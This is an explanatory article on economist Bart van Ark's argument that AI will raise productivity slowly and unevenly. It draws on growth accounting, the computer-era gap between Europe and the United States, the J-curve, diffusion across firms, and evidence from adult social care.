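# Bart van Ark on why AI's productivity gains will come slowly and unevenly

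## Bart van Ark and the lessons of the computer age

Bart van Ark is a Dutch economist at the University of Manchester who compares productivity across countries. He expects artificial intelligence to raise what people produce in an hour of work, but slowly and unevenly, because firms first have to invest in skills, management and new ways of working, and good practice then has to spread from the leading firms to the rest. He has made this case piecemeal, in papers, policy writing and a podcast, and much of it comes from his research on computers from long before ChatGPT. He opened a 2023 episode of the podcast, The Productivity Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity*, by reminding listeners that "potential is not the same as realisation".

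### A career in measurement

Van Ark started out at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, where he worked with Angus Maddison, the economist who reconstructed national incomes over many centuries. The publication list in The Productivity Institute's *Bart van Ark* begins in 1986 with a paper on Indonesian exports between 1823 and 1940. By 1990 he was comparing labour productivity in Dutch, French and British manufacturing. Over the next few years, before he turned to computers, he and British colleagues studied how vocational training was related to these differences.

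Much of his influence comes from two datasets. The Total Economy Database, which began at Groningen and later moved to The Conference Board, a business research group in New York, covers output, employment and hours for whole countries. EU KLEMS, which he built in the 2000s with Mary O'Mahony, Marcel Timmer and others, covers European economies by industry, so economists can tell a slowdown in factories from one in shops. The letters stand for the inputs it tracks (capital, labour, energy, materials and services).

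Van Ark was The Conference Board's chief economist from 2008 to 2020, according to The Productivity Institute's *Professor Bart van Ark*. He then led The Productivity Institute, a UK-wide research organisation headquartered in Manchester, from its start in September 2020. Jun Du, a trade and productivity economist from Aston University, succeeded him on 1 August 2026, according to Alliance Manchester Business School's *The Productivity Institute appoints Professor Jun Du as new Managing Director*. Van Ark remains a Senior Fellow of the Institute and Professor of Productivity Studies at the business school. A few months before the handover, *Aligning Resources for Productivity* (O'Mahony and van Ark, 2026) brought together the Institute's research from the previous three years.

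### Taking growth apart

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which can differ widely from income per head. Van Ark (2002), in *Understanding productivity and income gaps in the OECD area*, put the European Union 33 percentage points below the United States in income per head in 2001, but only 13 points below it in output per hour. Most of the income gap arose because employed Europeans worked fewer hours (1,609 a year, compared with 1,808 for Americans) and a smaller share of Europeans had jobs. Belgium, Norway, the Netherlands and France had slightly higher output per hour than the United States. Van Ark went on to study why European productivity had stopped catching up.

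To find out where growth in output per hour comes from, van Ark uses growth accounting, a standard method that divides it among its sources. In 2002 he split capital into information and communication technology (ICT) and all other physical capital. Later work, including his own, added intangible capital: lasting business assets without physical form, such as software, research, training, brands and organisational know-how. With capital split into tangible and intangible, the formula is

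$$\Delta \ln\frac{Y}{H} = s_T\,\Delta \ln\frac{K_T}{H} + s_I\,\Delta \ln\frac{K_I}{H} + s_L\,\Delta \ln q + \Delta \ln A$$

Here $Y$ is output, $H$ is hours worked, $K_T$ and $K_I$ are tangible and intangible capital, and $q$ is the quality of labour, meaning the education and experience behind an average hour of work. The symbol $\Delta \ln$ is close to a percentage growth rate. Growth in capital per hour is called capital deepening. Each $s$ is an input's share of total income, and the three shares add up to one. The shares serve as weights because in a competitive market an input earns what it adds to output. If tangible capital earns 30% of income, 1% more of it per hour should raise output per hour by about 0.3%. The last term, $A$, is total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that more or better labour and capital cannot explain.

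In an invented country, labour earns 60% of income, tangible capital 30% and intangible capital 10%. In one year, tangible capital per hour grows by 2%, intangible capital per hour by 5% and labour quality by 0.5%. These add 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points to growth in output per hour, or 1.4 in all. If output per hour grew by 2%, the remaining 0.6 points are TFP growth. A second invented country makes the same investments with the same workforce, but its output per hour grows by only 1.4%, so its TFP growth is zero. Van Ark's argument is mostly about this kind of difference in how much countries get out of the same investments.

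TFP is calculated as a remainder, though, not measured directly, so it includes data errors and business-cycle swings along with real improvements in how firms work. The method also assumes that a computer earns a normal return, like any other machine. Van Ark called this one of the most fundamental problems in treating ICT as a separate kind of capital, since any extra benefit from computers is then counted in TFP, where it is hard to separate from everything else. Still, the split is useful. RAND, the American policy research organisation, points out that a temporary surge of investment can raise labour productivity without an underlying gain in innovation, which would give a misleading picture of the long run.

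Computers also get more weight in these accounts than their cost might suggest. They lose value quickly, so their owners need a high gross return every year, and growth accountants use that return to set the weight. A fairly small but fast-growing stock of computers can therefore add a lot to measured growth.

### The revival that Europe missed

In 1987 Robert Solow, whose work thirty years earlier had given growth accounting its modern form, remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", in the wording of Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. Economists call this the Solow paradox. In the United States it held until about 1995. American output per hour then grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, before slowing to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence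 and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. The payoff from computers came late, and it lasted about ten years. (Van Ark later borrowed the term "installation phase" for this sort of wait, in *The Productivity Paradox of the New Digital Economy* (2016).)

Economists disagreed about what had caused the revival. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh attributed much of it to the industries that make computers, chips and software. Others, such as Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, saw firms elsewhere in the economy using the equipment more and more productively. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thought part of the acceleration was just the upswing of the business cycle. A country without a Silicon Valley would need to build one if the gains came from making ICT, but would do better to focus on its shops, warehouses and banks if they came from using it.

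Europe was the natural comparison, because European firms could buy the same computers. Gordon's *Why was Europe Left at the Station When America's Productivity Locomotive Departed?* (2004) reports that Europe's output per hour had climbed from 44% of the American level to 94% over fifty years. From 1995 to 2003, Europe's productivity grew half as fast as America's, and its output per hour fell back to 85% of the American level.

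In 2002 van Ark began with the obvious explanation, which was investment. The economist Francesco Daveri estimated that from 1991 to 1999 ICT capital added 0.94 percentage points a year to American growth, against 0.31 to 0.64 points in the European countries. But in the second half of the 1990s Finland, Germany and Italy increased their ICT investment more sharply than the United States did, without an American-style revival. So van Ark sorted industries into those that make ICT, those that use it heavily and those that use it lightly. The comparison suggested "substantial differences in the productive use of ICT", and he concluded that investment was unlikely to be the full explanation.

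He then turned to intangible capital and found that spending on software, higher education and research was only weakly related to productivity across countries. He argued that organisational capital, meaning how firms arrange their work, probably had a larger effect but was much harder to measure. This was a conjecture, which he made because the parts he could measure explained so little. A version of it is central to his view of AI.

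Six years later van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, attributed the divergence to the slower emergence of the knowledge economy in Europe. Timmer, Inklaar and colleagues (2011), in *Productivity and Economic Growth in Europe*, define the knowledge economy as the sum of the growth-accounting terms for labour quality, ICT capital per hour and TFP. The 2008 paper offers several compatible explanations, including that ICT investment contributed less to growth in Europe, that Europe had a smaller ICT-producing sector, and that its TFP grew more slowly. Van Ark and his co-authors gave the key role to market services, such as retail, wholesale, finance and business services.

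These industries buy computers rather than make them. Gordon had already reached much the same conclusion, tracing the difference mainly to wholesale trade, retail trade and securities trading. Two retailers with the same equipment could get different results, because a supermarket chain can put a scanner at every till and gain little until it uses the sales data to manage its ordering, deliveries and staffing.

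In *Market Services Across Europe and the U.S.*, Inklaar, Timmer and van Ark (2008) found that ICT investment and a better-educated workforce had contributed substantially to productivity growth in market services in all the countries they compared. The countries differed most in efficiency, measured by TFP. Yet the study found no evidence that growth in ICT use or graduate employment had brought spillovers, meaning efficiency gains beyond the direct contribution already in the accounts. Opening markets to new entrants had helped productivity in telecommunications but in no other service industry. These findings fit the idea that buying more computers was not enough. They do not show that the more efficient countries were ahead because they used computers well, since growth accounts measure differences in efficiency but not what managers did to produce them.

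Better evidence on that point came from research on firms. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found in 2012 that American firms had invested more in ICT and earned greater returns on it, and that higher scores for management quality accounted for the greater returns. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) summarize the work this way in *Mind the Gap*, a presentation at the Brookings Institution that asked whether AI adoption will open a second gap of the same kind. The management result, which comes from other people's data, is probably the strongest support for van Ark's reading of the computer age.

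The transatlantic gap has kept widening since. According to Bick and colleagues, productivity grew by 30% in Europe and 21% in the United States between 1980 and 1995. Between 1995 and 2025 it grew by 30% in Europe and 89% in the United States, or roughly 0.9% a year against 2.1%. Their chart labels the measure only as productivity and the area only as Europe, so the figures should not be combined with Gordon's. Research on the ICT gap mostly concerns the first of those three decades, so it would be a stretch to blame computers alone for the divergence over all three. Bick and colleagues say only that economists have attributed much of the divergence to the ICT gap.

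Van Ark seems to have concluded from this history that using a technology well matters more than producing it. This is an inference from his 2002 and 2008 papers, and the 2008 paper also lists Europe's small ICT industry among the possible causes. But he has long doubted that investment alone is enough. The Productivity Institute's list includes two short Dutch articles whose titles translate as "New economy will not survive through investment alone" (2001) and "Productivity improvement takes more than ICT" (2005). He raised the same point about AI in The Productivity Institute's 2023 podcast. After his guests explained how easy the new tools were to use, van Ark said he was "a little bit puzzled", because businesses that tried to build AI into their operations still seemed to need "a lot of additional stuff" to make it work.

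## Why he expects the gains to take time

Economists call this "additional stuff" complementary investment, meaning the spending on skills, data, processes and equipment needed to benefit from a new technology. A law firm can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon. But to get contracts out faster, it also has to put its old files in order, decide which drafts a partner must check, retrain junior staff and perhaps change how it bills clients. The firm pays for that work now and benefits later, if at all.

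Computers need a lot of this work because they are a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, they spread to most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions, many of which users have to come up with themselves. Van Ark, de Vries and Erumban (2019), in *Productivity & Innovation Competencies in the Midst of the Digital Transformation Age*, considered whether AI was the start of a new general-purpose technology. They treated it as part of the computer age because it still rests on the exponential growth of computing power. On that view, the history of the PC and the internet is an earlier stage of the same process rather than just an analogy for AI.

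They also distinguished how fast firms adopt digital tools from how fast they get better results from them. Firms had adopted the tools quickly, but the results were slow and uneven. Citing the consultancy McKinsey, they listed some of the difficulties of the transition: a company may have to run its old and new systems side by side, lose sales of established products to new ones, and use up its managers' attention.

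### The J-curve

Official statistics make the wait look worse than it is. Statisticians count a firm's new warehouse as investment, which is part of GDP. But if staff spend a month redesigning how orders move through the warehouse, statisticians treat their wages as a running cost, even if the new routine lasts as long as the building. National accounts count software, databases and research as investment, but leave out training, branding and organisational change.

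*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the consequences. At first, measured productivity growth is too low, because people spend hours on assets that are not counted as output. Later it is too high, because output rises without any measured investment to account for it. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce £50 of goods an hour. The firm adopts AI and moves some of their time into retraining and reorganisation. The last column shows the value of the goods they would otherwise have produced in those hours.

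| | Hours producing goods | Hours reorganising | Goods per producing hour | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting the know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | £50 | £50.00 | £50 |
| Year 1 | 900 | 100 | £50 | £45.00 | £50 |
| Year 2 | 950 | 50 | £52 | £49.40 | £52 |
| Year 3 | 1,000 | 0 | £55 | £55.00 | £55 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and then rises by 22% over the next two. If the know-how is counted, productivity stays flat in the first year and then rises by 10%, so both measures reach the same level. The example assumes that the reorganisation works. If it had failed, the firm would have wasted 100 hours a week, and the first-year figures would have looked the same.

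If van Ark is right about delay, most of the slowdown in American productivity growth has to be real, rather than growth the statistics miss. In the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) corrected American TFP for uncounted investment linked to research, software and hardware. The corrected level was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, and the effects of AI were still small. That works out to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year after 2004. Growth in American output per hour fell by 1.5 points, so uncounted investment explains perhaps a fifth of the slowdown, and less if the official figures were already missing growth before 2004.

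### Installation and deployment

He draws on Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological revolutions, to explain the real delay. In her scheme, entrepreneurs and investors first build out a new technology and experiment with it (the installation phase), and the whole economy learns to use it well only later (the deployment phase). Wladawsky-Berger (2019), who discusses this scheme alongside the J-curve, says each phase lasts roughly 20 to 30 years.

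In his 2016 article, quoted at length by the blog Conversable Economist (2017), van Ark applied these terms to what he called the New Digital Economy: mobile technology, the internet and the cloud. Businesses in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany were spending more and more on digital technology, but productivity growth had not visibly improved. The half of industries that spent most heavily on ICT accounted for 60% of the American slowdown since 2007, 66% of the German one and 54% of the British one. Van Ark took this as a sign that firms were having trouble absorbing the technology. He also cited a survey of more than 550 companies, about half of which had not started any "big data" project by 2015. He did not expect large gains for the economy as a whole "any time soon".

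He and his co-authors then became more hopeful. In *Is Europe's Productivity Glass Half Full or Half Empty?*, van Ark, de Vries and Jäger (2018) thought it unwise to dismiss a recent uptick in European productivity as a statistical glitch. The 2019 paper raised the possibility of a "tipping point", although its evidence was mixed. American output per hour grew by only 0.6% a year from 2013 to 2017, and industries that make digital goods and services, which made up 8.2% of GDP, accounted for 0.5 percentage points of that. In the European Union, industries that use digital technology heavily contributed four times as much as their American counterparts.

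In *How not to miss a productivity revival once again* (2021), van Ark, de Vries and Erumban called time lags the most important reason for the slow payoff. They speculated that the recovery from COVID-19 could bring larger medium-term gains than the previous 15 years had. Six months later, in *Productivity and the pandemic* (2021), they found no clear departure from the slow pre-pandemic trend.

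Van Ark's longest historical version of the argument is *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver as promised?* (2022), a chapter he wrote with Martin Fleming, also of The Productivity Institute, for the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index. They adapt Perez's dates. Installation ran from 1829 to 1847 for steam and railways, from 1875 to 1893 for steel and electricity, and from 1908 to 1929 for oil and mass production. Each installation period ended in a financial crisis, and deployment then lasted between 26 and 45 years. Van Ark and Fleming date the start of the computer age to Intel's microprocessor in 1971 and its crisis to 2008–2009. They describe the years after that only as a "potential deployment period ahead".

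They did not think AI had reached deployment, since only 6.6% of American firms used any AI-related technology in 2017. Data, computing power and skilled people were all scarce. For example, a company could use deep learning to forecast what its customers would buy, but the computing might cost more than the better forecasts were worth.

Van Ark and Fleming do not assume that deployment will follow automatically. In their account, a country can wait for the gains and never get them. Britain's industrialists in the late nineteenth century had low fixed costs and familiar markets, so it made sense for them to keep relying on their existing factories. Firms in Germany, Switzerland and the United States reorganised around the new technology, and the British fell behind.

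### Generative AI in the 2023 podcast

Discussing generative AI in The Productivity Institute's June 2023 podcast, van Ark called AI "a very complementary type of technology", which has to connect with software, hardware, data collection and even bioscience before it raises productivity. He described the available forecasts as "courageous attempts", and pointed out that Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 1.5-point gain came with a range from 0.3 to 2.9. He thought the hard part was getting from known effects in individual uses to an effect on whole firms and economies.

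Lea Samek, an economist at the OECD, partly answered his puzzle about the extra work. The specialist skills Samek had described were found mainly in firms that develop or maintain AI, and a firm that buys AI off the shelf may need far fewer of them. But Samek also reported research by OECD colleagues on firms that only use AI. The large ones tended to be more productive, though not necessarily because of AI alone. Cloud computing, fast broadband and staff with ICT skills mattered a great deal.

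When Erik Brynjolfsson argued that this wave would move faster than earlier ones, van Ark did not object. "So, we're not starting from scratch in that sense," he said. That is consistent with his earlier work, which describes how firms can adopt a tool quickly and still be slow to gain much from it.

### What the intangibles data show

*Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?* (van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, 2024) is the most detailed check on the argument. It compares 1996–2007 with 2011–2019 in the United Kingdom, the United States and nine EU members, which it mostly combines into one area. It leaves out real estate and services that are mainly public, such as education and health care. The data end in 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot show any effect of generative AI.

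Firms were still shifting towards intangibles. Between the two periods, intangible investment rose from 15.1% to 17.7% of value added in the United States, from 14.9% to 16.2% in the United Kingdom and from 11.4% to 13.6% in the EU countries. By the later period it exceeded tangible investment in all three areas. But the stock of intangible capital grew a little more slowly than before (3.2% a year in the United States, down from 3.5%). Many intangibles lose their value quickly, so firms have to keep replacing them to maintain their stock. Growth in tangible capital slowed much more, from 2.7% to 1.1% a year in the United Kingdom and from 1.7% to 0.4% in the EU countries.

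The next table shows where the slowdown in output per hour came from. Figures are in percentage points a year, and the parts do not always add up because of rounding.

| | Nine EU countries | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, 1996–2007 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Growth in output per hour, 2011–2019 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Change | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| From TFP | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
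| From tangible capital per hour | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| From intangible capital per hour | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| From labour quality | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

TFP accounts for about half of the British and American slowdowns, and most of the rest comes from tangible capital. Firms in these data also cut back on equipment and buildings, which counts against the view that they already have the equipment and lack only the skills and management to use it.

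The accounts count training, branding and organisational work as output, so they give another estimate of how much growth the official figures miss. Without that adjustment, the American slowdown would have been 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.7, and the British one 2.3 instead of 2.0. The effect is small, much as the J-curve estimates suggest.

Intangibles could still have played a larger part through spillovers, which would show up in TFP. So van Ark and colleagues tested whether TFP grew faster in the industries and years where intangible capital per hour grew faster. They looked separately at intangibles related to technology, such as software and research, and those related to business practice, such as training and organisation.

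The results were weak. In the EU countries, technological intangibles were associated with faster TFP growth in both periods, but business intangibles were only before 2008. In the United Kingdom, the link between business intangibles and TFP growth was positive in the early period and slightly negative in the later one. In the United States, neither type had a clear positive link with TFP growth in either period.

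Results were somewhat better for combinations of investments. TFP grew faster when business intangibles and computer hardware grew together, in the EU countries in both periods and in the United States in the later one. But the economists estimated 30 such combined effects, and some of the significant ones were positive and others negative, so the favourable cases are not strong evidence. They call the analysis preliminary, partly because investment and TFP can influence each other.

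They concluded from this that governments should encourage broad investment, in machines and buildings as well as in software, training and organisation. That seems reasonable, since the growth accounts clearly show a collapse in tangible investment. There is much less evidence for the claim that tangible and intangible capital reinforce each other.

### Does the argument fit any delay?

Van Ark placed the digital economy in its installation phase in 2016, and in 2024 he and his co-authors were still suggesting that it might be there. A prediction that the gains will come later is hard to refute if it gives no date. The starting point has also changed. In 2016 he was writing about mobile technology, the internet and the cloud, but the 2022 chapter puts the start in 1971. By that count, the computer age had gone 51 years without a deployment phase, while no earlier installation phase on the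 same list had lasted more than 21 years. A footnote in the 2024 article even credits strong British and American growth in the 1990s and early 2000s to the "deployment" of digital technology.

In his defence, van Ark's 2016 forecast was correct for at least the next few years, and people who expected the cloud and smartphones to bring a quick revival were wrong. His argument gives no date for the gains, but it implies that firms make the complementary investments first and that productivity then picks up first in the industries that made them. Evidence that firms had reorganised thoroughly and seen no gain, or had made large gains with hardly any reorganisation, could count against it. Slow growth alone is poor evidence for the argument, because weak demand after the financial crisis or a growing difficulty in finding new ideas could also have caused it.

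In the 2024 article, the industries that invest most in intangibles accounted for 1.5 points of the British slowdown, against 0.5 for all other industries, and for 1.0 point of the American one, against 0.6. This is hard to explain if the trouble was mainly that some industries adopt late, because the heaviest investors should then have slowed least. Van Ark and colleagues acknowledged that the finding pointed to problems among the most advanced industries as well as the laggards. In 2016 van Ark had interpreted a similar pattern among heavy users of ICT as support for his view.

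The J-curve, which implies that whoever invests most should have the deepest dip in productivity, offers only a limited reply here. The 2024 accounts already count intangible investment as output, which should remove most of the dip that comes from measurement. The J-curve could still explain losses missing from the data, such as those from managers being distracted.

A better reply is that the intangible-rich industries had more growth to lose because they contributed more to begin with. In the United States, their contribution to growth halved, from 2.0 points to 1.0, while that of the other industries fell by about three quarters, from 0.9 to 0.2. In the United Kingdom, both groups' contributions fell by roughly 70%. The intangible-rich group lost proportionally more only in the EU countries, where the overall slowdown was small. The pattern is therefore less damaging to van Ark's argument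 than it first appears, but it does not support his argument, since industries slowed whether or not they had invested heavily in intangibles. He and his co-authors suggest that high up-front costs may have concentrated the gains in a few large firms and slowed the spread of the technology to everyone else.

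## Why he expects the gains to be uneven

Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology and of good ways of using it. Van Ark thinks slow diffusion will limit what a country gains from AI, because a few excellent firms can't raise average national productivity much on their own. Colleagues of his raised the same concern about digital tools in *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth?* (2023). They argued that a minority of firms were already using these tools to raise their productivity, so the real question was why most were so slow to adopt them.

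### From one task to the whole economy

Suppose AI lets people get 30% more done per hour on certain tasks, and those tasks fill a quarter of working hours at the firms that use it. Output per hour at those firms rises by 7.5%. If they make up a fifth of the economy, the national gain is

$$0.30 \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.015$$

or 1.5%. Spread over ten years, that adds only about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. If the same tool reached three-fifths of the economy, the gain would be 4.5%, and if it reached every firm it would be 7.5%, without any improvement in the technology. Until the other firms catch up, the adopters are also 7.5% further ahead of them.

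This arithmetic assumes that firms can use all the extra output. A law firm that drafts contracts 30% faster needs either clients who want more contracts or other work for its lawyers. In *AI and productivity*, Tera Allas describes how gains get lost along the way, which she calls the "ladder of leakage". The account is hers, not van Ark's, although she contributed to a volume on productivity policy that he co-edited in 2025.

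Her ladder has six steps, and gains can be lost at each. A worker who finishes a report an hour early may simply have a quieter afternoon. Even if the worker uses the hour, the rest of the team may still work the old way. A team's savings may be too small to change anyone's hours, and cautious managers may keep a person checking even low-risk work. A department can become more efficient without the firm moving its budget to anything more valuable. A firm that does all of this well may still win customers slowly, because switching suppliers is a nuisance. Finally, the economy may shift towards activities where productivity grows slowly. If half the gain in the invented example were lost inside firms, the national figure would fall from 1.5% to 0.75%.

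Allas thinks the main bottleneck is moving time, money and people to better uses. She cites research on American firms from 2011 to 2019, in which the growth of more productive firms added 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth and the exit of less productive ones added another 0.5. Together these made up nearly half of the total. Productivity at comparable British firms hardly grew. Her figures suggest that a technology can also spread when firms that use it well take over from those that do not. Van Ark writes more about helping the others catch up.

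### The firms that stopped keeping up

In the Economics Observatory's *What explains the UK's productivity problem?* (2024), van Ark and Mary O'Mahony named poor diffusion as one of three causes of Britain's weak productivity, along with low investment and disjointed policy. They used official data for 1998 to 2019 that sort firms outside finance into ten groups by output per worker. The top group kept improving after the financial crisis and now provides most of what growth there is. Most of the slowdown came from the sixth to ninth groups, whose firms are more productive than the median firm but less productive than those in the top group.

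Van Ark and O'Mahony say most of the lost growth would have come from fairly good firms, which is slightly awkward for an argument about laggards, meaning firms far below the productivity of the leaders in their industry. Britain does have many laggards. The consultancy BCG reports that the country's tail of low-productivity firms is longer and further behind than in 1997, and van Ark and O'Mahony describe many firms at the bottom as barely surviving.

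They conclude that these firms stopped benefiting from the leading firms' technology and innovation, and that stagnant trade, changes in foreign investment and weak links to global supply chains made the slowdown worse. The data show which firms slowed down but not why, so poor diffusion of technology is an interpretation. A decent exporter whose foreign customers stopped buying would look much the same in the data as a firm that had failed to learn from the leaders.

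Van Ark looks to skills and management for much of the explanation. *Productivity Through People* (2024), a Productivity Institute guide for heads of human resources that he wrote with Marion Devine of The Conference Board, cites a ten-country study in which the average firm was only about a third as productive as the top 10%. According to OECD research, the human side of a business, including its skills, managers and diversity, accounts for about a third of the gap between the most productive firms and the median. Highly skilled people make up about a third of the workforce at the top firms, roughly twice the share at the least productive ones. In knowledge-intensive industries, managers make up 18% of employees at the top firms and 11% at the least productive.

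Some of the causation could run in the other direction, since a successful firm can afford more graduates and managers. The OECD estimated that a typical company could close at most 16% of its gap with the leaders by hiring more and better managers. Van Ark and Devine recommend redesigning jobs and organisational structures for AI, because individual workers were already experimenting quickly on their own. One executive they interviewed said that a big barrier was "people's inability to imagine work differently".

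He makes a similar argument about places. Britain came fourth in the 2023 Global Innovation Index, but relatively few companies work in its specialities, which include AI. Birmingham, Glasgow and Manchester are well behind both London and comparable cities in continental Europe. Van Ark and O'Mahony also describe a vicious circle in skills. Firms that get by on cheap, low-skilled work have little use for advanced training, so fewer people and colleges invest in it. If a firm in such a place later wanted to reorganise around AI, it would presumably struggle to find the staff.

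### Who adopts AI

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *More than just plug and play* that large British firms are 10 percentage points more likely to use AI than smaller ones. The gap has persisted even though the tools have become cheaper and easier to use. They also cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which 70% of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia said they used AI. But most executives used it for less than two hours a week, and more than 80% reported no effect on productivity. The number of firms that adopt a technology is therefore a poor measure of how much it has changed the way they work.

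Coyle and colleagues, most of whom work at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, tested whether better-managed firms were more likely to adopt AI. They took management scores from a 2020 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and checked which of the same firms used AI in 2023. Measuring management first makes it less likely that AI had improved the scores. The score runs from 0 to 1 and covers how a firm solves problems, tracks its performance, sets targets and handles promotion and training. The researchers left out firms that had only tested AI and the half of respondents that considered it irrelevant to their business. That left 1,292 firms, about a third of which used AI.

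Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, those with a management score 0.1 higher were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. Tracking performance and setting targets had the clearest links to AI use. Management scores predicted the use of cloud computing less than half as strongly, and did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. This suggests that well-run firms don't simply buy more of every technology. Firms with several sites were more likely to use AI if local sites could decide on new products.

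This supports van Ark's view that management matters, but the effect is modest. A management score one standard deviation above the average, or about 0.16 higher, implies about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of using AI. Management and the other characteristics together explained only about 2% of the variation in who adopted. The survey also measured only whether firms used AI, not how well they used it. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that managers who already monitored their staff closely might have wanted AI for surveillance. The study also had funding from the same research grant as The Productivity Institute, so it is not completely independent of van Ark's circle.

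Another result gives his view less support. Firms that went on to adopt AI already had higher sales per worker than the other firms (£268,800 against £193,500). But once the researchers allowed for management, size and industry, more productive firms were no more likely to adopt it. So this sample does not show AI going mainly to firms that were already ahead for their size and industry. Other research they cite does find more adoption among larger and more productive firms.

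Across countries, too, Bick and colleagues found more AI adoption where management practices were better. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, stress American dynamism, the ease with which new firms enter and workers and capital move to better uses. They think this dynamism helps new technologies spread, although it has weakened in recent years. Either explanation would give the United States an advantage with AI, as it had with computers. But countries differ in so many ways that the correlation is weak evidence that better management causes adoption.

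### When the least experienced gain most

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps between workers is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions could show beginners what the best agents did.

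This was fast diffusion, but it took place inside one company. The effects across companies depend on which ones adopt AI. In the invented example below, half of each firm's staff are new, and AI makes new staff 30% more productive without helping anyone else.

| Problems solved per hour | New staff | Experienced staff | Firm average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firm, before AI | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Leading firm, with AI | 10.4 | 12 | 11.2 |
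| Weaker firm, before AI | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Weaker firm, with AI | 5.2 | 6 | 5.6 |

If only the leading firm adopts AI, the gap between its new and experienced staff shrinks from 4 problems an hour to 1.6, but the firm goes from being twice as productive as its rival to 2.24 times as productive. If both firms adopt it, the leader is again twice as productive as its rival.

The call-centre result could still count against van Ark's forecast. Weaker firms tend to have fewer highly skilled people, so they may have more to gain. If three-quarters of the weaker firm's staff were new, AI would raise its average by 20%, against 12% at the leading firm, narrowing the gap between them. His expectation of uneven gains therefore depends on weaker firms adopting AI later or using it less well. That expectation would be in doubt if cheap, ready-made assistants helped weaker firms adopt good practice without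 much reorganisation.

### Public services and Baumol's cost disease

The last step on Allas's ladder is Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol distinguished between industries where productivity grows quickly and those where it hardly grows. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* explains that the prices of services such as health and education tend to rise faster than the prices of goods.

Suppose a factory worker and a care worker both earn £15 an hour. Machines then double the factory worker's hourly output, and the factory doubles the wage to £30. The care home has to raise its pay to £30 too, or its staff will leave. The factory's labour cost per item hasn't changed, but an hour of care now costs twice as much, even though the care home's staff are no less efficient.

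If people go on buying care, national productivity growth slows as well. If output per hour grows by 2% a year in four-fifths of the economy and not at all in the rest, the average is 1.6%. If the slow part expands to two-fifths, the average falls to 1.2%. AI could speed up software and finance and still add less and less to average growth, unless it also helped in hospitals and care homes.

Van Ark treats Baumol's cost disease as something governments can manage. In *Public Sector Productivity* (2023), he, Joel Hoskins and Nina Jörden argued for investment at every step between a public budget and the benefit to the public. He returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter, "Is Baumol's cost disease still haunting public services productivity?" Recent research gives his view some support. According to *New Measures of Public Service Productivity*, better methods suggest that British public-sector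 output has grown about 0.5 percentage points a year faster since 1997 than older figures indicated. They also show that public services can gain or lose productivity depending on investment and stable funding. But *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026) found some of the patterns Baumol predicted, particularly in prices.

His most detailed work on AI in a single sector is about care for older and disabled adults in England. In *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care*, Hoskins and van Ark (2025) report that public spending on this care rose by 45% in cash terms between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while the number of people served rose by only 5%. By the ONS's quality-adjusted measure, productivity in care for older adults fell by nearly 16% between 2010/11 and 2022/23. The preferred official measure leaves out care at home.

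Hoskins and van Ark distinguish between doing the same task better and replacing it with a different one. A tool that writes up a social worker's visit improves an existing task. A camera that detects falls can replace one task with another, because staff can watch the recording and decide whether to call an emergency team. The largest savings may come from helping people stay at home, since a place in a care home costs the council much more.

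AI can also create problems that cancel out its benefits. In a hospital study they cite, clinicians said they would trust a sepsis-detection system more if it raised fewer false alarms, each of which takes up staff time. Scheduling software that minimises travel may send a different carer every day, which makes visits longer and reduces trust.

Few of these tools are widely used. English councils put about 1% of their spending into technology-enabled care, and even in Japan only about 10% of care homes used any AI or robots in 2023. The evidence that might persuade others to adopt them is thin. In one review of AI in nursing care, 83% of the studies relied on laboratory data.

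Hoskins and van Ark found obstacles throughout the care sector. Smaller care homes often have no technical expertise, 21% of care staff are too busy for digital training, and councils short of money buy care by the hour instead of forming long partnerships with providers. Hoskins and van Ark refer to the J-curve, but a council that is already drawing on its reserves may not be able to wait for the rewards. This seems to be van Ark's strongest case for uneven gains, since the places that most need higher productivity have the least time and money to prepare for it.

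### What he would have governments do

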